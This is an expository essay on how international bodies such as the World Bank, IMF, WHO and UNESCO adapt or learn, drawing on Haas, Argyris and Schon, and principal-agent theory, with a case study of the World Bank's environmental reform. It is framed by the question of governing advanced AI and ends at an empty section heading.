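# How International Bodies Learn, and Whether They Could Adapt Fast Enough for Advanced AI

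## What does it mean for an international body to learn?

An international body is an organization that governments set up to deal with problems they share. Its member states make the decisions, and most such bodies also employ a permanent staff. Governments founded four of the best-known bodies in the 1940s, with the Great Depression and the Second World War fresh in their minds: the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944, the United Nations in 1945 and the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948. All four now do work that their founders did not foresee.

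The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve within months, and governments have begun to discuss what international bodies should do about them. A body designed for the problems of 1945 would have to change a good deal to be useful, so it matters how such bodies have changed before and how long it took. The people who run an organization can change it by adding dozens of tasks while thinking as they did at the start, or by coming to a new view of what causes the problem and what the organization is for. In *When Knowledge Is Power*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1991) called the first adaptation and the second learning. Before taking up that difference, it helps to know who in an international body can change anything.

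### Who can change what

The founding treaty sets out a body's purposes, creates its organs and fixes how members vote. Only the member states can amend it, and doing so is usually hard. An amendment to the United Nations Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A body's mandate, meaning what it may do, is easier to change, because members can extend or reinterpret it by ordinary decision. Most change happens this way. Haas observed that members usually alter a body's practice first and bring its constitution into line later.

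An assembly of all the member states sets an international body's broad policy and approves its budget. A smaller governing board, made up of states or people they appoint, meets more often and supervises the work. In many bodies each state has one vote, but in the World Bank and the IMF a country's votes depend largely on its financial stake, and in the Security Council five states hold permanent seats and a veto. Under any of these rules, there is often a dominant coalition, a group of states whose agreement is enough to carry decisions. In the World Bank it was the donor countries.

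The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by an executive head such as the World Bank's president or WHO's director-general. Its officials can draft the program, decide much of how to carry it out, and bring problems to the members' attention, but they cannot amend the treaty or overrule the members. Their freedom to act depends heavily on where the money comes from. A body funded by annual dues and voluntary gifts is vulnerable to its largest contributors. Haas noted that the United States' decision to cut its share of the budget in United Nations agencies from 25 percent to 20 percent threatened to ruin programs. The World Bank is instead funded by capital subscriptions, bond sales and the interest on its loans, and Haas credited its president and staff with almost complete autonomy from governments.

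Committees of outside experts advise both members and staff. They seldom decide anything, but they are one of the main ways new knowledge reaches the organization, and it matters whom they answer to. Some experts sit as independent individuals and some take instructions from their governments. Others belong to an epistemic community, a network of professionals who agree on what causes a problem and want policy to reflect that view. The economists whom Raúl Prebisch gathered at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America were one such network, and they eventually took over the secretariat of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development.

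Haas traced a body's work through five steps. Member states make demands, the body turns the demands into an agenda and then into a program, the program produces outputs such as loans or peacekeeping troops, and the results satisfy or disappoint the members. Dissatisfied members make new demands, and the sequence starts again. Only the agenda and the program take shape inside the body, so it is shorthand to say that an international body learned. On Haas's account, the learners are groups of officials, some in the secretariat and some in national ministries, who work together on a problem and come to agree on a new way of seeing it.

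### Adaptation and learning

In adaptation, officials add or drop activities without examining the beliefs that justify the program as a whole. They look for better means to the same ends, and may add new ends without asking whether these fit with the old ones. In one of Haas's examples, WHO's staff could revise its family-planning work when new contraceptives appeared, without asking whether the program itself made sense. In another, the IMF created several temporary lending facilities in the 1970s for countries in trouble after the oil crisis, without rethinking its general view of how a country's payments come into balance. Haas did not mean the word as an insult, because he thought it took considerable skill for an international body to handle conflicting demands from several groups of states at once without a basic rethink.

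When an international body learns, its officials question the beliefs themselves. They break the problem down, reach a different explanation of its causes, and redefine the body's purpose accordingly. Consensual knowledge makes this possible. It is an account of cause and effect that the parties concerned accept for now and keep testing. This testing separates it from ideology, though Haas admitted that the line between them is often hard to see. In the mid-1930s, Keynesian economics, which holds that governments should manage total spending to prevent slumps, still looked like an ideology in the United States. Ten years later it provided the common ground for founding the World Bank and the IMF.

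An international body can learn in this sense without improving. The new account may be simpler than the old one, or worse. Haas's definition includes regress as well as progress because he wanted to identify learning without first deciding which lessons were right.

His main illustration is the World Bank. In 1945 the problem it had to solve was how to rebuild Europe. By 1955 it was how to spur industrial growth in developing countries, and by 1975 it was how to end poverty there. These facts are the same in both versions of the story, but the purposes connect differently.

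Suppose first that the Bank adapted. When their work in Europe was done, its members and managers looked for other borrowers and added industrial loans, and later loans for the poor. Nobody worked out how a dam or a railway leads to factories, or how factories lead to less poverty. Nobody had a new theory of economic development, and no cohesive group of experts was pressing one on the management. By 1975 the Bank would have had more purposes but the same ideas about how development happens.

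Now suppose the Bank learned. Each earlier purpose became a means to the next. Roads and power stations were worth paying for because they brought industrial growth, and growth was worth having because it reduced poverty. A network of economists persuaded the Bank's management of a theory of development that connected the three. Haas called purposes that fit inside one another "nested." If growth turns out not to reach the poor, staff who hold the theory have a reason to lend differently, whereas staff who have only a list of purposes can keep pursuing each one.

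Haas judged that the World Bank had learned, and dated the change to the late 1960s. Until then, its lending rested on the "trickle-down" theory that investment in large projects would eventually benefit everyone. Economists and other specialists came to doubt this and argued that new techniques could help the poor directly. After Robert McNamara became president in 1968, lending spread to agriculture, nutrition, land reform, family planning, housing and education. This is decent evidence that the Bank changed its beliefs about causes, because the specialists doubted a specific causal claim and the new loans followed from rejecting it.

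Yet Haas's own account of the Bank contains much of the first version. The Bank kept lending for infrastructure and energy under the new approach, and its new departments never fully replaced the old ones. He conceded that much of the redefinition consisted of adding problems without integrating them. He also thought the knowledge behind the program became less consensual as its ambitions rose, which is the opposite of what his definition of learning requires. He acknowledged that some observers disputed his verdict. The Bank was his best case, but it was mixed even before its doctrine changed again in the 1980s.

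In the study of companies, the organization theorists Argyris and Schon drew a similar distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning in *What Is an Organization That It May Learn*. In single-loop learning, people notice that results have fallen short of what they expected and change their methods, or the assumptions behind them, but keep the same standards of success. For example, marketing managers might see sales drop and devise a new campaign. In double-loop learning, people change the standards as well. The image of the loops comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's example of a thermostat. Opening or closing a valve to hold a set temperature is the single loop, and changing the setting is the double loop.

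Their longer example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division in order to grow. The division invents products that the firm doesn't know how to sell, and bringing them to market would disrupt the predictable routine that its managers also value. Running the division more efficiently makes the conflict worse. The managers have to ask why they want growth, what sort of predictability they need, and which goal to put first.

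Haas's adaptation roughly matches single-loop learning, and what he calls learning roughly matches double-loop learning, but they differ in two ways that matter for judging real cases. The first is how they treat new beliefs about causes. A manager who revises an assumption about why sales fell but keeps the sales target is still in the single loop. Haas put new beliefs about causes at the center of learning, and usually wrote as if new purposes would come with them. New purposes may not follow, so it is safer to ask separately whether a body has changed its beliefs about causes and whether it has changed its purposes.

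The other concerns power. Argyris and Schon did not count it as learning if one faction in the firm simply outvotes the other, because neither side is then likely to understand the conflict any better. Haas used a looser standard. He reported that only the donors generally accepted the new thinking about poverty, and that they prevailed through votes and persuasion, though borrowing countries frequently opposed it. He still called this learning, since new knowledge had changed the donors' minds. By Argyris and Schon's standard, the donors learned something but the Bank's membership as a whole did not. That seems more accurate, and it is a reason to ask whose beliefs changed.

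### Three models of change

Haas sorted the histories of international bodies into three patterns, two of adaptation and one of learning.

He called the most common form of successful adaptation "incremental growth." A stable dominant coalition runs the body. When other states complain, the coalition lets some of them join and expands the program to suit them, without giving up what it already had. Tasks and budgets build up, and because no common theory connects the tasks, members can drop any one of them without much harm to the rest. The pattern lasts as long as new demands arrive slowly and resemble the old ones.

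Haas admitted that "turbulent nongrowth" is a misleading name, because the body's budget and staff may keep growing. Its members no longer agree, and coalitions with conflicting aims compete for control without any of them winning for long. Each coalition has its own experts, so more knowledge can make matters worse, as every side becomes surer of its own part of the problem while the whole gets harder to see. The body still adapts in the sense that it survives and provides some services, but its programs become incoherent and may obstruct one another.

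The learning pattern is "managed interdependence." Leading states from opposing camps grow tired of the existing arrangement and form a new inner circle. Experts supply a persuasive new analysis, the executive head brokers a deal based on it, and the members rebuild the program around one central idea that connects its parts. This is the rarest of the three patterns. Haas wrote that only the World Bank had followed it consistently, and he described it partly by deducing what learning ought to look like.

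He then coded each body at ten-year intervals after its founding. The three that he used to introduce the models came out as follows.

| Years after founding | World Bank | UN collective security | UNESCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Incremental growth | Incremental growth, with a failed attempt at managed interdependence | Turbulent nongrowth |
| 20 | Managed interdependence | Incremental growth | Turbulent nongrowth |
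| 30 | Managed interdependence | Turbulent nongrowth | Turbulent nongrowth |
| 40 | Managed interdependence | Decline | Decline, with a failed attempt at managed interdependence |

Collective security is the United Nations' work of preventing and ending wars between its members. In Haas's account, it reached its high point under Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who responded to the Suez crisis of 1956 with peacekeeping, a practice the Charter's drafters had not planned. Hammarskjöld and his successor U Thant used peacekeeping again in the Congo and Cyprus. In these operations officials began to treat peace, domestic stability and economic aid as one problem, so Haas recorded an attempt at learning. The attempt did not last because the coalition behind each operation broke up after the crisis, and the members could not agree on a permanent way to pay for peacekeeping.

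UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, never had a cohesive coalition or an agreed task. In the late 1970s developing countries, with Soviet support, tried to give it a task by building its program around fairer access to communications technology and tighter national control over news. Western governments rejected the plan, and the United States and Britain left the organization. UNESCO failed because its members never agreed on what the problem was, whereas collective security had a working routine that its members could not finance.

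The coding is imprecise about dates. It puts the Bank under managed interdependence at year 20, in the mid-1960s, while Haas's narrative has incremental growth lasting until McNamara arrived in 1968. A few years hardly mattered for Haas's purposes, but they matter a great deal for judging how fast such bodies change, so the dates can't be taken from the models alone.

### How to tell learning from other change

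A change in policy does not prove that anyone learned. The political scientist Jack Levy made this point in *Learning and foreign policy* (1994) about the end of the Cold War, which some scholars explained by the rise of a new generation of Soviet leaders with shared beliefs. He wrote that one must show both that the leaders held those beliefs and that the beliefs, rather than other factors, shaped the change in policy. The same test applies to any international body whose program shifts after a crisis, because the shift may have happened after its officials changed their minds or after its largest contributor had a change of government.

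Experts make the problem worse because, as Levy pointed out, when they disagree, political leaders can pick the ones whose ideas justify what the leaders already wanted. An epistemic community that seems to have persuaded a dominant coalition may only have been the one the coalition found convenient. Haas partly answered this objection. He did not regard knowledge and power as rival explanations, and he argued that powerful states often use their power to put new knowledge into effect. In the World Bank's case, he could also rule out that the United States dictated the result, because McNamara pursued his policies against opposition from the Nixon administration. Levy's objection still holds where no one has looked closely at who wanted what, and when.

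Learning can also happen without a change in policy. Levy cited research by the political scientist Sarah Mendelson, who argued that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had already concluded that Soviet troops should leave Afghanistan but thought a withdrawal politically impossible. In *When does policy learning lead to policy change*, Plümer described a sequence in which people first change their beliefs about a problem, then their preferences about what to do, and then the policy. If the process stops at beliefs or preferences, the policy stays the same. If all three change but are inconsistent with one another, the new policy does not reflect what its makers learned.

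A changed belief can also be wrong. Argyris and Schon borrowed the term "superstitious learning" from the organization theorist James March to describe lessons that people draw because one event followed another. Managers who see profits rise after a new policy may credit the policy when the real cause was a better market. Staff of an international body who see an epidemic fade after a reform could easily make the same mistake.

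In a part of his opening chapter titled "A Typology Is Not a Theory," Haas denied that his sketches of the Bank, the United Nations and UNESCO were full explanations or a basis for confident prediction. They were ideal types in the sense of the sociologist Max Weber, simplified patterns against which to compare real cases. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, a survey of his work by former students and friends, traced this caution to a conviction he held throughout his career. He doubted that general laws of political behavior would hold across times and cultures, because human beings reflect on what they do and can change their goals. The label "managed interdependence" therefore explains nothing by itself, and each use of it needs evidence that it fits the case.

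Four questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. Did the body change its account of causes? The best evidence is a stated belief that its officials or members gave up, together with something they stopped doing as a result. Haas held that an organization whose members have learned cannot carry on with practices that they now recognize as mistakes.
2. Did it change its purposes or its rules? If the members only added tasks, they adapted.
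3. Did practice follow? Some decisions are symbolic, and show only how states line up on an issue. Others depend on a few individuals, and Argyris and Schon noted that an organization can lose a new understanding when the people who carry it leave.
4. How long was the lag?

The lag is the time between an event that shows a need for change and the change in practice. It has four parts: noticing, agreeing, entry into force and practice. Suppose an epidemic spreads because a government kept quiet about the first cases. Officials or member states first have to notice that the existing reporting rules failed. The members then have to adopt new rules. Those rules have to enter into force and bind the members, which for a treaty often means waiting for enough of them to ratify it. Finally, health ministries have to change how they report cases. Each part depends on different people, and a body can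 be quick at one and very slow at another.

The parts do not always come in that order. Haas found that members often change what a body does before they change its legal texts. The lag then ends when the practice changes, even if the amendment comes much later. Members may also adopt a rule, and even ratify it, without anyone behaving differently. In that case the lag continues, even if the official history dates the reform to the year of the treaty.

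## Why do most international bodies adapt rather than learn?

Ernst Haas thought learning was rare, and he and his son Peter later tried to count how often it happened. Haas and Haas (1995), in *Learning to Learn*, compared how thirteen bodies in the United Nations system responded to environmental damage at about the same time. In 1987 the Brundtland Commission reported on the environmental harm that accompanies economic growth, and governments then began preparing for the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. The public expected every agency to show that it had changed, and the agencies feared losing work to one another. Because all thirteen faced much the same pressure, differences in their responses probably came from the bodies themselves.

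Haas and his son checked whether each body had formally changed its mandate to control the environmental harm its own work caused. They also looked for procedures to assess the environmental impact of projects, and for new programs that reflected causal links experts agreed on, such as the link between pollution and public health. Ten of the thirteen bodies had introduced impact assessments, but this meant little, because small units with no leverage over the rest of the organization often did the assessing. Only the UN Environment Programme, the World Bank and WHO had the new programs, and only the first two also had the mandate.

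Of the thirteen bodies, the Environment Programme and the World Bank were judged to have fully learned to combine environmental concerns with their traditional work. WHO and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) were judged to have partly learned to do so. After a world climate conference in 1990, WMO shifted money from weather monitoring to climate research. By 1993 climate and environmental work took up 30 percent of its scientific and technical budget, but only 13.5 percent of its total budget. Most of the other nine added a few disconnected activities to their existing work. Almost all of the thirteen reacted only once the problems had become obvious.

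Haas and Haas then described what set the learners apart:

- Staff are in constant contact with universities, advocacy groups and other outside experts, and the executive head does not try to restrict this.
- The secretariat recruits on merit, and its officials are largely independent of their home governments.
- Experts on the new problem work inside the operating divisions. The World Bank's first environment department stood apart from these and had no leverage.
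- Members decide by consensus, which avoids both the bitterness of majority votes and the blockages that come with vetoes.
- A dominant coalition agrees on the main principles and backs the program.
- Money comes from capital subscriptions or the coalition's voluntary contributions more than from annual dues.

### How much can thirteen cases show?

The Environment Programme is a doubtful example of a learner. Governments created it to work on the environment, and it got credit for the mandate it had from the start, in 1973. It may well have improved its programs, but its staff never had to give up an older purpose. That leaves the World Bank as the only full learner that started out with different beliefs, and Ernst Haas had already judged the Bank a learner in his earlier book. Two assistants helped collect and code the information, but the article reports no check on whether people unfamiliar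 with the theory would have reached the same verdicts.

Some of the traits also follow from the definition of learning. If learning means applying consensual knowledge to policy, then any body that learns will rely on consensual knowledge and on the epistemic communities that supply it. Merit recruitment and consensus decisions are more informative, since a body could have either without learning. But with two full learners and more than a dozen recorded characteristics, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

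However, most of these doubts, if correct, mean that learning is even rarer than the study suggests. The Environment Programme, for example, may not belong among the learners. So the finding that most bodies simply added new activities to their old ones holds up fairly well, but the list of traits is better treated as a set of hypotheses.

The environment was also a comparatively easy problem. Haas and Haas expected learning mainly where experts largely agree and governments share the experts' values. The natural sciences come closest to meeting the first condition. Haas and Haas thought learning was possible in economics, but they expected adaptation at best on human rights and collective security. Expert consensus seldom lasts, and they guessed that international arrangements built on it would be stable for perhaps a decade.

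### Pressure from member states

In the 1980s, American campaigners and the United States government pressed the World Bank's board over the Bank's environmental record. A skeptic could say that the Bank changed simply because its most powerful member wanted it to, and that the ecologists arrived afterward.

Principal-agent theory explains this more generally. Member states, the principals, delegate work to the secretariat, their agent. The staff know more about the daily work than governments do and have their own interests, so what they do drifts away from what members want. Members can correct this by choosing who gets hired, monitoring the work, adding procedural checks and writing tighter contracts. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, added that a secretariat serves many principals, who may want different things. They also noted that instructions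 pass down a long chain, from a government to its representative on the board and then to the executive head and the managers.

This theory can explain adaptation without referring to what officials believe. When members disagree, the easiest bargain is to give each camp its own program, so that nobody has to settle which account of causes is right. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore prefer a different explanation, but they wrote in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that governments that can't agree rule out the better policies and leave officials to choose between "the bad and the awful."

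Nielson and Tierney tested their model on the World Bank's reforms and lending between 1980 and 2000. They argued that it explained both the staff's drift and how members could correct it. Gutner called principal-agent theory the most promising approach to international bodies in *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005), but questioned how new their model was and criticized their methods and data. Nielson and Tierney defended their work in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005).

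The theory also has trouble with the World Bank's earlier turn to reducing poverty, which McNamara pursued against the Nixon administration's opposition. Support from other donors could explain this, but only if one identifies the leading members and their wishes before looking at what the staff did. If any coalition that happens to agree with the staff counts as the principal, the theory can explain every outcome.

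### Habits inside the secretariat

Barnett and Finnemore argued that bureaucracy itself causes much of the trouble. Rules make a large organization predictable and specialization lets it handle complicated work, but both narrow what the staff notice.

In some of their examples, staff fitted their goals to the procedures they already had. According to one observer, World Bank staff kept their existing ways of collecting data and drew up development goals from the results, instead of choosing goals first and then collecting the data they needed. United Nations officials held elections in war-torn countries even when the evidence suggested it was too early, because an election signals that an operation has succeeded.

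Staff may also apply a method where it doesn't fit. The UN envoy Yasushi Akashi avoided using force in Cambodia, with some success, and then did the same in Bosnia. His critics argue that force would probably have protected the safe havens there.

Isolation makes such habits worse. Economists dominated the World Bank for much of its history. James Ferguson compared the Bank's report on Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew, and found that it described a country that hardly resembled the real one but had exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve. After the United Nations operation in Somalia, officials held conferences to draw lessons from it, but Jarat Chopra observed that the organizers had arranged them so that nothing damaging to the UN's record could come out. Barnett and Finnemore expected the worst results where a body has a vague mission, gets little feedback and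 employs many people with the same professional training.

That last condition is hard to reconcile with the traits of learners, since Haas and Haas wanted secretariats full of well-qualified experts. The two accounts are compatible if the benefit comes from a mix of professions. On either account, it would help the World Bank to hire ecologists to work beside its economists and engineers, but hiring better economists would not help much if the problem is that everyone there already thinks like one.

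Barnett and Finnemore used their cases as illustrations and called for closer research. The cases can't show how often a body's culture blocks change, or how much governments are to blame for giving contradictory instructions. Barnett and Finnemore accepted that states' demands can override a body's internal culture and can also cause the conflicts inside it.

*Learning from environmental actors about environmental developments* (Böhling, 2002) offers a reason why new ideas can enter an organization and still change little. Staff who work mostly with outsiders, consulting experts and negotiating with ministries, pick up new ideas early. They filter what they pass on, partly to avoid overloading colleagues and partly because they have interests of their own. The rest of the organization relies on procedures, and staff who follow them find new perspectives disruptive. The organization therefore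 becomes more flexible where it deals with outsiders but stays much the same elsewhere. Böhling expected more learning among staff who plan policies than among those who carry them out.

Her paper is theoretical and calls for empirical research, but the comparison of thirteen bodies gives it some support. UNESCO's environmental units worked with scientists whom governments did not closely instruct, and they created a program that studied people and their natural surroundings together. Haas and Haas judged that these units had learned while UNESCO as a whole had only adapted. The impact assessments assigned to weak units at other agencies fit the same pattern.

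More recently, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The United Nations Innovation Learning Journey* followed 60 new initiatives in ten UN organizations over four years and reported that hierarchy and strict reporting lines kept some people's views from being heard. This mechanism is more ordinary than Böhling's, but its effect would be similar.

### Evaluations that flatter

Staff can't correct a failure that nobody reports. UN bodies now produce over a thousand evaluations a year, up from several dozen in the late 1990s, and members rely on them to find out what worked. *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, 2023) examined 1,082 of these reports, published by nine UN bodies between 2012 and 2020. The study used a language model to sort almost a million sentences into positive judgments, negative judgments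 and neutral description. The model classified about 89 percent of sentences correctly.

The study found that reports were more positive when an operating unit, such as a country office, had commissioned them than when the body's central evaluation unit had. In executive summaries, which are often all that busy delegates read, 55 percent of the judgments were positive in reports commissioned by operating units, compared with 46 percent in those commissioned by the central unit. A typical summary has about 60 judgments, so the difference comes to five or six more positive ones. In the main text the gap was about half as wide.

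This doesn't prove that anyone slanted the findings. Operating units may commission reports on different kinds of work, and a single project is easier to do well than an organization-wide strategy. When the researchers allowed for the type of activity and for each body's size, autonomy and general performance, the gap in the summaries shrank to about five points. A gap remained, but they had no independent measure of how well each activity had gone. Some bias seems likely, though it is probably smaller than the unadjusted gap suggests.

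It made no clear difference whether member states or management controlled the evaluation unit's budget, staff and agenda. This fits poorly with an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Explaining the political use of evaluation in international organizations* (Eckhard and Jankauskas, 2020), which argued that formally independent evaluation units lean toward whoever controls their budget. The units may still do so in ways that a count of positive sentences would miss, for example in choosing what to evaluate.

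Pressure can also come from companies. Malik and Stone linked inflated project evaluations at the World Bank to lobbying by multinational firms, mainly American and Japanese. They found no sign of geopolitical influence on individual projects, though other scholars had found it in decisions about whole countries. This counts against a simple version of principal-agent theory in which only governments direct international bodies.

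### Reform under financial pressure

In 2025 donors suddenly cut or delayed their payments, and many UN bodies fell into a funding crisis, according to the United Nations System Staff College (UNSSC, 2026). In March of that year, Secretary-General António Guterres launched UN80, a reform program that combined budget cuts, a review of mandates and proposals to restructure the whole UN system. According to *The UN80 Initiative as a Productive Failure* (2026), the restructuring proposals produced relatively limited results. Donors could evidently force cuts within months, but there is little sign so far that the cuts led officials to rethink what their organizations are for.

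In a 2025 UNSSC survey, 123 people who sponsor or manage change in UN bodies were working on three or four change initiatives at once on average, most often digital transformation, culture change, efficiency, new processes or staff communications. In Haas's terms these are mostly adaptation. The share who named competing priorities and lack of time as a challenge rose from 17 percent in 2023 to 74 percent in 2025, a jump so large that differences in the question or in who answered may explain part of it. Columbia SIPA's *We must build Reform Capacity into the UN's Operating System* blames the weak results of UN reforms on the lack of any capacity to keep improving once attention moves elsewhere. The UN does have a division, created in 2017, that tracks reform projects.

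*The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) draws on six cases and more than 100 interviews to examine how leaders and staff respond when a body's existence is at risk. Some fought hard and others were more cautious. How well they could fit their response to the threat depended on leadership, organizational structure and ties to outside networks. Good leadership and outside ties are also among the traits of bodies that learn, but a body can survive without learning.

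*Survival or Dissolution*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning to explain why the World Food Programme lasted while the International Refugee Organization dissolved. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of learning from the usual explanation, that governments still wanted one body's services and not the other's.

The legal scholar Kuo (2024) argued in *Governing with Limited Learning Capacity?* that international bodies lack two of the ways states learn, democratic debate and an executive branch. Kuo's examples were the Security Council after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the IMF in the eurozone crisis and WHO early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This may help explain why learning is rare, but it can't explain why the World Bank changed more than most of the other twelve bodies, since the Bank lacked the same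 two ways of learning.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true of the same body. They differ most in what we would expect to happen first when a body changes, so the order of events is the best way to test them.

| Explanation | What should come first | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts persuade a dominant coalition (Haas and Haas) | A new account of causes that most experts share | The body takes on a new purpose while experts are still divided |
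| Member states control the staff (Nielson and Tierney) | Leading members change what they want, then use appointments, checks or money | Staff change course against the leading members' wishes |
| Rules and professional culture resist change (Barnett and Finnemore) | The body hires different kinds of staff, or faces criticism it cannot ignore | The same staff drop an old routine soon after members ask them to |
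| New ideas stay at the edges (Böhling) | New units and pilot projects appear, long before core operations change | Core operations change first, or almost at once |
| Evaluations flatter whoever commissions them (Eckhard and colleagues) | Outsiders report a failure that internal reports had played down | An operating unit abandons a practice because of an evaluation it ordered itself |

Many reforms will combine staff learning with political change. Suppose a body's staff have published doubts about a policy for ten years, and the policy changes within months of an election in its largest member state. The staff's knowledge shaped the new policy, but the election determined the timing. The reform looks quick when measured from the election, but it came at least ten years after the staff first published their doubts, and most of that time was spent waiting for members to agree.

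## Did the World Bank learn from its failures?

The World Bank is the strongest candidate for an international body that learned. Of the thirteen bodies that Haas and Haas compared, it was the only full learner that had older beliefs to give up. They judged it on its environmental reform. The reform's main events have fairly firm dates, so we can check whether experts, member governments or the Bank's own staff moved first.

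### From the Amazon to a binding rule

The Bank had environmental staff long before it reformed its environmental practices. *The Bretton Woods Institutions and the Environment* (Lindenthal and Koch, 2013) traces this history from 1970 to 2012 using official documents, earlier scholarship and campaigners' reports. In 1970, two years before a UN conference on the environment, Robert McNamara appointed an environmental adviser and set up a small unit. The next year the Bank began requiring staff to consider a project's effects on the environment, but gave them no procedure to follow. It issued guidelines in 1975, but these were voluntary and staff often ignored them. Until 1983 the environment office had only three specialists, who could comment on projects but could not monitor them or enforce the guidelines.

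Meanwhile the Bank kept financing large works. One of its most notorious failures was a highway through Rondônia, in the Brazilian Amazon. BYU News reports, in *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*, that settlers poured in once the road was finished, cleared vast tracts of forest and brought diseases deadly to the Indigenous people. American campaign groups raised the alarm about such projects in the early 1980s. Direct appeals to the Bank failed, so they turned to its member governments, above all the United States, its largest shareholder. In 1985 leaders in Congress threatened to withdraw funding. In 1986 the United States rejected a project on environmental grounds and threatened to oppose a planned increase in the Bank's capital.

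Barber Conable, the World Bank's new president, conceded in 1987 that the Bank had been "part of the problem in the past." During a general reorganization that year, he created a central environment department, hired more specialists and promised far more lending for forests. The department proved to have no leverage, so the Bank placed environmental specialists inside each operating division. According to Haas and Haas, these specialists drafted procedures for assessing a project's likely effects.

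Accounts differ on when the rules became binding. Lindenthal and Koch date this to 1987, when Conable made his other reforms, while Haas and Haas cite the Bank's 1989 Operational Directive on Environmental Assessment. The later date is safer because it comes from a specific document.

The binding rule therefore came six to nine years after the campaigns began and nineteen years after McNamara's unit opened. The Bank employed people whose job was to notice the problem, and most of the delay came from getting the management and the leading members to agree that it mattered enough to constrain lending. Once the United States put the Bank's capital at risk, the directive took about three years.

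### Pressure or persuasion?

Haas and Haas regarded the outcome as learning. By 1994 the Bank had added nearly 200 environmental specialists, many of whom belonged to an ecological epistemic community. These specialists saw development and the environment as much more closely connected than the Bank's economists and engineers did. From 1989, staff reappraised nearly 75 percent of projects to compensate for possible environmental damage, and they reworked a loan to Madagascar to support conservation.

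The order of events fits Nielson and Tierney's explanation better. The threats came first, then the president's admission, then the hiring. For *Delegation to International Organizations*, they sorted the Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 into five types: traditional, agricultural, financial, social and environmental. Traditional loans, mostly for infrastructure, made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types, and environmental projects later reached 17 percent of the total. Nielson and Tierney found significant improvements after 1985 and 1992, the two years when congressional leaders threatened the Bank's funding.

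Two threats are limited evidence, especially because 1992 was also the year of the Rio conference and of an independent study, championed by Conable, that confirmed earlier criticisms of the Bank. Any of these could explain a shift in lending after 1992. The 17 percent figure also depends on how researchers classify loans. Powers, Roberts and Tierney (2009), in *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?*, argued that the budgets inside individual projects measure environmental spending more accurately than descriptions of whole projects. Tierney worked on both studies, and the later argument is a reason to treat the earlier totals as approximate.

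Still, the expert account doesn't explain why the Bank acted only in 1987, when its own specialists had been offering guidelines since 1975, and pressure from Congress does. That pressure explains much less about what the Bank did. Congress could threaten to withhold money, but ecologists and other specialists wrote the assessment procedures, and campaigners had supplied Congress with its argument. Most likely, outside experts persuaded a powerful member country, that country forced the Bank to hire people who agreed with those experts, and the new staff changed the rules. This leaves open whether the thousands of people already working there changed their minds too.

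### How far the rules reached

Weaver (2009), in *Hypocrisy Trap*, examined the gaps between what the Bank says, decides and does. She argued that the Bank worked hard to make its image greener while its operational practices changed much less visibly. She originally traced such gaps to the Bank's culture. In *The hypocrisy of the World Bank*, Weaver (2024) added pressures from member states as a cause, which brings her account closer to Nielson and Tierney's.

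The Bank's own evaluators supplied much of the evidence for this gap. They found that project staff did not always apply the environmental rules wholeheartedly. This was partly because the Bank rewarded staff for preparing projects and getting them approved, and gave little attention to supervision. Members tried to close the gap. In 1993 the executive board created an inspection panel that took complaints directly from people harmed by a project, and from 1994 the Bank assigned an environmental manager to each project with a potential impact. But in 1996 the Bank moved decisions to its country directors, and some regional teams then enforced the rules more strictly than others. The inspection panel found that some staff regarded the rules as "idealized policy statements."

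Two decades after the directive, the Bank had largely changed how it designed projects but not how it ran them. An evaluation covering 1999 to 2008 rated the preparation and appraisal of projects 85 percent satisfactory on environmental and social safeguards, and found that the administration broadly supported the aims of the rules. But more than a third of projects had inadequate environmental supervision once they were under way. Environmental specialists had too few resources and were often not properly part of the supervision teams.

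Lindenthal and Koch judged this record using Argyris and Schon's distinction between the beliefs an organization states and the beliefs its staff act on. In their view, only the stated beliefs changed before 2008, first from "business as usual" to "do no harm" and then to "promoting the good," which they called single-loop learning. They saw signs of double-loop learning from 2008 to 2012, because managers agreed to revise the environmental rules and in 2012 opened a two-year consultation that included outside critics.

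This last judgment is the weakest part of their study. A consultation shows whom managers were willing to hear, but it is little evidence of what loan officers believed. Lindenthal and Koch called their judgment a first interpretation of recently published documents, and said that researchers would need to interview staff and campaigners to test it. Later work offers it little support. Nägele and Thiemann (2025), in *Towards a green, clean, resilient world?*, used digital text analysis to compare the Bank's environmental rhetoric with its policy, and still wrote of "organisational hypocrisy."

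Lindenthal and Koch's comparison of the World Bank with the IMF is more convincing. The two organizations have the same member countries and similar boards, and both were criticized for environmental damage. In 1991 the IMF's board asked staff to pay more attention to environmental problems that could affect a country's economic stability. Staff objected that "we are a monetary institution, not an environmental one," and that the World Bank was better equipped. They took up environmental measures when these also served the Fund's usual aims, such as cutting subsidies for harmful chemicals or raising energy prices. The IMF did not set up an environmental team until 2001, and Lindenthal and Koch found only single-loop learning there through 2012.

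The contrast suggests that similar members and similar criticism are not enough to produce the same change. But members asked less of the IMF than of the Bank. They did not extend the IMF's mandate to environmental protection, and they opposed attaching environmental conditions to its loans. A simple principal-agent account could therefore explain most of the difference without assuming that the Bank's staff learned faster.

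Haas and Haas's verdict looks too generous. They wrote in 1995, six years after the directive, when the new specialists and procedures were the most visible part of the reform. The Bank changed its rules and stated purposes and hired staff with a different account of causes, but most of the existing staff seem to have treated that account as an extra requirement. The Bank learned in part, mainly by hiring people who already had the knowledge it needed.

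### How staff learn from loans

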